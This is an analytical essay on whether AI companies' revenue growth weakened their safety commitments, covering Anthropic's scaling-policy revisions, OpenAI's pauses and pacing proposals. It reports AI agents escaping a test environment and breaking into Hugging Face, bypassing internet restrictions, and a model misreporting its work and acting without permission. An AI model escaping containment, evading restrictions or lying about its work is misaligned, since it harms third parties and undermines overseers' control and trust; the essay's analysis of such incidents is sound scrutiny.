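Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. PC Gamer quotes the policy as implicitly requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes a later version, in which Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

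Even the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By May 2025, the policy also covered cases where a model needed stricter safeguards that were not yet ready. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which might not require a pause.

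In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains narrower promises about "highly capable" models, which are those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would roughly double the pace of AI progress. How Anthropic will respond to such a model depends on its competitors.

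| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every close competitor can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor can't | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

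The last row matters most in a close race. The old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals did less, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic promises to raise if it has a clear lead or if its rivals do more. Frontier companies' leads have lasted only months, so Anthropic would rarely be clearly ahead, and a single careless rival is enough to release it from the second promise.

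Anthropic also moved some future security measures from its own plans to its recommendations for the whole industry. These include defences strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. It kept all its existing protections.

A change to the rules on AI research may matter sooner. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable. The new threshold is much higher. In July 2026, Anthropic added that a constant pace of progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that a constant pace gives little reason to expect runaway self-improvement, which the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic can therefore be below the threshold while relying on AI for most of its programming, as it did in September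 2026, when Claude wrote about 90% of the company's code contributions.

Some of the changes made Anthropic more open. It must now publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally. In April 2026, when its revenue run rate was above $30 billion, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

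Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but later viewed it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They still worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now don't trust any AI company's safety commitments.

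Anthropic clearly weakened its safety promise. To show that it also weakened its safety practice, someone would have to identify a model it released after February 2026 that the old rules would have blocked. That is very hard to do because the old rules had exceptions.

### Was revenue a reason for the change?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to economic growth and competitiveness. And one company acting alone might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, such as a security standard that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". The first set of stricter safeguards, by contrast, had come at a reasonable cost to the business.

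Revenue isn't on that list, but Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The best evidence for a link with revenue comes from an interview that Dario Amodei gave shortly before the revision. "We’re under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," he said, adding that Anthropic's safety work made this harder. He said the company was "trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going", after tenfold growth in each of the previous three years. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports Amodei's view that a company that sits out the race will "lose and stop existing".

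Amodei was describing the company's general situation and didn't connect it to the pause promise. But the interview shows that he felt pressure to maintain growth, as well as to keep up with rivals, at about the time the company dropped the promise.

Growth also made the promise more expensive to keep. A pause that cost Anthropic a tenth of its annual revenue would have cost about $4 million in 2023 and $1.4 billion at the run rate of February 2026. The loss would have been the same relative to the company's size, but by 2026 Anthropic was taking on large fixed bills for compute, which a pause would not reduce.

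Williams and Freund write that a company has a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers expensive safeguards or a pause. That reason becomes stronger as the company has more sales to lose. Dropping the promise reduced the temptation to understate risks, but only by making it easier to go ahead despite them.

### Testing time, staff and spending

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly afterwards. In it, OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with its "faster cadence of model deployment". That statement is the most direct written evidence that faster releases changed how OpenAI tests for danger.

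Shorter tests can be as good as longer ones. A company that replaces one six-month test with six one-month tests does as much testing, and automated tests can check more cases in a day than people can. But some failures take a long time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for long periods. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures before restoring access.

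Estimates of safety staff are much weaker evidence. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that, by a rough estimate, the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such count depends on whether it includes engineers who secure data centres or filter users' requests, and people who spend half the week on safety. A single count also can't show whether the number of safety staff is rising or falling.

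Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on keeping AI true to the company's mission. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes no explanation from either. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its work that August. If Freedman is right, the need to keep skilled staff limits how far a company can cut back on safety, even when its customers don't mind.

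The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 as it got ready to go public. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that both sides agree senior staff in separate teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The work has continued, and we would need evidence about its quality to tell whether the new arrangement is worse.

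Spending would be a better measure than headcount, since much of the cost of safety is compute. But the published breakdowns of Anthropic's and OpenAI's costs don't separate safety research from other research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) does estimate that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the compute it monitors. If an AI agent uses $100 of compute, OpenAI spends roughly another $20 on other AI systems that check what the agent is doing. The figure varies widely between tasks and covers only monitored work, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's total compute goes to monitoring.

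In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024, when its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have been only 2% of the company's total once that total had grown tenfold.

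### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Around the time it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

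The direct cost was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the February run rate even if it had all been paid in one year. The label could have led to a bigger loss, because companies that work for the military might have had to drop Claude too.

No large loss followed the refusal. Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between mid-February and early April, though its revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, which shows the decision was popular with the public. But downloads are free, and most of Anthropic's growth came from programmers and businesses.

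The dispute has continued, and the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model on 3 September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic has therefore accepted a lasting loss of business, though not one large enough to slow the company noticeably.

Within about a week, Anthropic gave up one safety promise and defended another while its revenue was the same, so revenue growth alone can't explain both decisions. Keeping the pause promise might one day have meant losing its place among the leading developers, which Amodei considers a matter of survival, while refusing the Pentagon meant losing one customer. Both decisions make sense if Anthropic will accept losses for its principles unless it fears falling behind.

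The refusal had a limited effect on what the military could do because OpenAI quickly stepped in. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement still allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

### Restricted and withheld models

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos only to selected companies, including Apple, because a model that finds serious security flaws in software can also exploit them (MacRumors (2026)). Those companies can use the model to fix flaws in their products before attackers find them.

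Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue this restriction has cost. The company's sales still rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while the restriction was in force. Anthropic also had more demand than its compute could serve, so it could earn money by running other models on the chips that Mythos wasn't using. But growth slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz blamed the relative weakness of the models that customers could buy. Withholding the strongest model from most customers may have contributed to the slowdown.

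OpenAI's restraint in 2026 began with an accident in July, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

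OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the finished model, Astra, refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. In another test, OpenAI set very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding computer systems open to attack. The earlier model tried to break into them in 56% of simulated trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

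A rough upper limit on the cost of the two-week pause is roughly $600 million a quarter in lost revenue. This assumes that all of OpenAI's 49% revenue growth in the third quarter depended on the paused work, in which case revenue at any later date would be about 6% lower than without the pause (1 − 1.49^(−2/13)). The true cost is probably far smaller, because OpenAI had other models to sell and some research continued.

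OpenAI's conduct matched its written rules only loosely. For a model with Critical cyber abilities, the 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. When OpenAI issued its warning about Astra, it paused only the work that didn't yet meet its new security controls. It could reply that it hadn't confirmed the Critical rating, and that the new controls were the safeguards the framework required. But OpenAI wrote the controls and decided which work met them while it also wanted to finish the model. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the update in mid-August. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

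On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

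The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, customers it competes for with Anthropic. OpenAI had launched new models at the event in the past, so it gave up a good chance to win sales. The loss was limited because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and selling well, and customers waited at most eight weeks for a successor, a GPT-6.2 model that OpenAI was offering in ChatGPT by 23 November.

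The model's faults would also have annoyed paying customers, since businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to hold the model back, whether or not it cared about harm to anyone else. A stronger test of its priorities would be whether it held back a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

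That month, OpenAI also paused training on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The new monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). These models weren't for sale, so customers had no part in the decision. The pause is better evidence than the GPT-6.1 case that OpenAI would slow its own research because of a risk to others, though the company could resume whenever it judged the risk acceptable.

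The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman also signalled that the company wouldn't go ahead with its share sale amid growing safety risks. Large losses and falling technology shares gave the company other reasons to wait.

By November, the extra checks had become routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and then to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

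### Do business customers pay for safety?

AI companies often claim that safety helps them win business customers. If that were always true, revenue growth would strengthen safety even without rules or public pressure. Others say that customers find safety measures a nuisance and will switch to a supplier with fewer of them.

Economic theory suggests that customers will pay mainly for safety that protects them, such as assurance that an agent will stay within its instructions and report its work truthfully. Investors also care about this kind of safety. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about misbehaving models was whether AI companies "can scale".

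Safeguards against misuse, by contrast, mainly protect the public from a few malicious users, and they inconvenience honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but when a business runs the model through its own software, the task stops.

Large customers notice mistaken stoppages most. If a safeguard wrongly stops one task in 200, someone who runs five tasks a day will see a stoppage about every six weeks. A company that runs 10,000 a day will see 50 daily and may need staff to deal with them, so it has good reason to try a model that interrupts it less.

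Jain said that OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within its agreed task against preventing "laziness", where the model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Customers want persistent models, but persistence can also lead a model to work around a security barrier. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models but was worse at staying within limits.

The Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, but its aims were unusual, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what banks or software companies want. Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that safety attracts customers either, because they may have chosen Claude for its coding ability and put up with the safeguards. Researchers would need to see what customers do when two models are equally capable and differ only in their safeguards to separate these explanations. Amodei's remark that safety work makes commercial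 pressure harder to bear suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect customers to cover the full cost of that work.

### Companies that depend less on AI revenue

If AI revenue were the main cause of weaker safety practice, companies that earn little from their models should be more careful than Anthropic and OpenAI. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, is a rough way to check this. A panel of outside experts grades each company on its risk assessments, safety framework, openness and other practices. These are the grades from the first three editions.

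| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The two companies that depend most on selling AI had the best grades by the end of 2025. None of the five had a lower grade than a year earlier, although OpenAI's annual revenue had more than tripled and Anthropic's had grown twelvefold.

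The grades are too crude to measure a trend precisely. The institute changed its list of indicators and some of its experts between editions, so part of the improvement may come from those changes. Companies can also raise their grades by publishing more, without making any model safer. All three editions came out before Anthropic dropped its pause promise and before the accidents of summer 2026.

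The ranking is more reliable than the trend, because the experts judged all the companies in an edition by the same standards. The ranking counts against the idea that AI revenue makes a company careless, but it doesn't show that revenue improves safety practice, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety before they had a product to sell.

Google and xAI have also released models before publishing safety documentation for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its documentation only weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one the following month. Google could support itself with advertising income and xAI had little revenue of any kind, so neither was protecting a large income from AI models. Both were trying to catch up with or overtake rivals.

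### Rivalry, politics and new evidence of danger

The wording of the frameworks also points to rivalry as a cause. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor is careless, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on who is ahead and how careful the others are. Neither company gave itself an exception for falling sales. Both probably care about rivals partly because rivals take customers, so rivalry and revenue aren't entirely separate causes. But a company with no sales could have written the same exceptions if it believed it had to stay at the frontier to have any influence.

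Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for this situation. He told Axios that they spent years resisting regulation that would have bound them all, and that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives". Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes it can't act alone, it should push harder for laws that apply to everyone.

Politics and new laws can explain some changes in safety practice without reference to revenue. Politics has pushed companies in both directions. Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory climate for part of its retreat. But *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for weeks in summer 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cyberattacks. Companies have also written down more of their safety practices because the law requires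 it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how it meets new rules in California and the European Union.

The companies have also learned more about the risks, which early on sometimes made them less cautious. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own didn't call for stricter safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became more careful because its models had attacked another company and its next model was better at finding security flaws. It added new controls within weeks of the attack, whereas its revenue had been growing for years.

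Companies don't all respond to a danger in the same way. In August 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also entered outside systems during tests, though only because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Anthropic had far smaller losses than OpenAI, so financial strain doesn't readily explain why Anthropic continued while OpenAI paused. The difference in the accidents is a simpler explanation. Anthropic later delayed training a powerful model.

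Revenue still has an indirect effect that is hard to measure, because it gives managers more to lose by stopping development. Freedman expects the length and strength of OpenAI's efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework provides a test of this effect. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that rule before it had a Critical model to sell.

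## Why do company leaders call for a slowdown while competing?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a legal limit on how fast AI companies can use their models to build better ones. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). Both companies kept selling competing models to many of the same customers.

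A leader who fears the technology might call for limits while still competing, because slowing down alone could let someone less careful take the lead. A leader who wants good publicity, or rules that hold back competitors, might do the same. To tell these motives apart, we need to compare what leaders asked of everyone with what they gave up themselves.

### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build powerful systems, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic world held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He also called AI's economic value a "trap". With trillions of dollars a year at stake, he wrote, US policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures such as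 stricter limits on chip exports.

Amodei did see room for a "slight moderation". He thought democracies could gain a few years' lead by denying chips to authoritarian countries, then spend some of that lead building AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their own companies. He thought much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

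In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*).

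By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

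Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

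The acceleration can't have surprised him much, since he had predicted in January that AI's contribution to AI research would "accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years". The Hugging Face attack better explains the change, because it was the kind of concrete evidence he had said he was waiting for.

Amodei's January worry about authoritarian countries is harder to dismiss. He says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they couldn't slow down by a year or two without losing their lead, unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap. Amodei wants both, but he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

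Between the January and September essays, Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $65 billion. Over the same period, Amodei became more willing to slow down, even though his company had more sales to lose. He didn't give revenue as a reason, and the summer's accidents are enough to explain the timing. But the leaders of a company short of money might have found a slowdown harder to consider.

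### What other leaders supported

OpenAI's leaders began arguing for a slowdown before Amodei's September essay. When the company paused some training in August, Altman called for common safety standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab knew enough about alignment and monitoring to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared standards.

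In an essay, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but also said that "broader interventions are required", the Tribune reports in *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises a more awkward point from the essay, that developers can steer AI research and have so far mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement. On the day Pachocki published the essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

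Altman quickly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither of them endorsed the whole plan.

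Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. He said OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Altman accepted that such precautions would slow progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, but he didn't propose a specific limit on the pace.

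Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse but do little about the dangers that worry Amodei and Pachocki most, because an unreleased model can still speed up research or escape from a test.

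Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction of Amodei's plan "correct" but said the details needed work. He preferred an industry-wide standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In July, he had proposed creating one inside the US government, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, objected that the body would test for danger with no plan for what to do if it found any (Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*).

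Hassabis was already open to slower progress. In January, he said of the shortages slowing the industry that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). But in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that governments would almost certainly get the rules wrong if they regulated something nobody fully understood yet, and that bad rules would do more harm than none, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He may see a body that keeps updating its tests as safer than a fixed law, but his position is well short of Amodei's.

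Google showed no sign of slowing its releases. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Since Google doesn't depend on revenue from Gemini, its pace is further evidence that companies hurry because of competition as well as the need to cover their costs.

### Evaluators and shared thresholds

Any agreement to slow down depends on each company knowing whether the others are keeping to it. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, much as bank regulators place supervisors in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

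Anthropic committed to this without waiting for rivals and began working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders can therefore already learn details about a company's pace that they once had to guess. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that evaluators have less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

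In OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose a series of capability thresholds. A developer could go beyond each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can reliably monitor what the model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November.

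OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. The score also depends on the text. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so nobody else can check them or compare another model with them.

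According to 凤凰网, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from teaching models to reason step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, and more dangerous, without crossing a perplexity threshold. A workable standard would need a shared set of texts that no model had seen in training, as well as tests of what the finished model can do.

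In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants thresholds, but as part of a law. The law he outlines would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that had become more capable without matching improvements in safety. Altman and Brockman don't say in their post how their thresholds would be enforced, but Altman had welcomed a federal safety framework in September, so the omission doesn't imply opposition to a law.

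### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most specific proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before that model speeds up the next round of research.

How much this slows a company depends on how much faster its researchers would work with the new model. During the wait, they continue with the old one. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast, the work they do during a wait of *W* days would have taken only *W*/*k* days with it. The next model therefore arrives *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days later.

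| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days later | 12 days later | 18 days later |
| Twice as fast | 7 days later | 30 days later | 45 days later |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days later | 54 days later | 81 days later |

METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is near the top row. If AI caused the whole doubling in a year, in three equal steps, each new model made research about 1.26 times as fast. The calculation probably overstates the delay, because some parts of research, such as training runs, take just as long whichever model the researchers use.

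The rule would burden companies little today, but much more if AI took over most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit will matter most. It wouldn't stop AI from improving itself. Amodei would also exempt safety work, so a company could avoid the rule by describing its capability research as safety research.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time.

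### Why ask for 90 days and adopt 14?

At the speeds in the top row of the table, a company with three new models a year would lose about 54 days a year if it were the only one to adopt the 90-day rule. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 135 days, which is longer than most leads at the frontier. With a 14-day rule, it would lose about 8 days a year now and 21 in the faster case. If every company had to wait 90 days, none would fall behind the others because of the rule.

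Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and let competitors gain ground, which gives it a good reason to ask for a common limit that it won't adopt alone. OpenAI makes the same argument about its thresholds, and adds that it often makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, this uncertainty can keep two companies racing even though each would slow down if it trusted the other.

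The delay alone doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped at 14 days, though. At today's speeds, the 60-day wait would delay each model by about 12 days. Anthropic had just accepted a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, so it could probably have accepted the 60-day wait too. Amodei calls the current rule an experiment, and a short trial of an untested rule is reasonable. But Anthropic hasn't shown that a longer one would put the company at risk.

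In September, Altman talked with staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement might be hard to reach. That month, a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website urged companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. If one large developer refused, the others would still have to either slow down and lose ground or carry on.

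Amodei also wants to stay near the front because he hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and its rivals copy it to attract researchers and customers. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators, which is a good example of the strategy working.

Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can influence them to some extent even if it isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that this weakens the case for racing to be first, particularly if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

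### The six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Amodei said no accident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety by January.

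Headlines that Anthropic had delayed its "next AI model" made this sound like a late release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, and had delayed full internal use of one model. The release pause could affect sales much sooner than a delay early in training, because a model at that stage is months from sale anyway.

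The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic hasn't said how many people it moved. The benefit is hard to judge from the total, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training begins. It also found that the delay wasn't new, since Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A false statement in the prospectus could have had legal consequences, so even this critic believes that some kind of delay took place.

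Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leads last only months, and it is about half of a three-month lead. The real loss of revenue is probably much smaller than the 16% in the earlier six-week example, because Anthropic had new models to sell in the meantime. It released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. The rise added about $260 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by its listing. Some investors may have welcomed the delay, perhaps because they thought it made an expensive accident less likely.

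One day's gain is weak evidence of the essay's effect. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy them had to buy the shares. Anthropic was up only about 8% in early trading and the rest of the gain came later, as we would expect if index funds were buying. An estimate of the essay's effect would also have to subtract any general movement in AI shares that day.

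Investors had known about the training delay since October, so the share price should already have reflected it. The shares had also been volatile since the listing. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over many safety announcements, but Anthropic has been public for less than a month.

### Sincere concern, marketing or regulatory capture?

If the leaders are sincere but afraid to act alone, we would expect them to make some sacrifices themselves and ask for larger ones only if everyone shares them. Anthropic and OpenAI have broadly done this. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Both companies did pause, though these estimates of what they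 gave up are their own.

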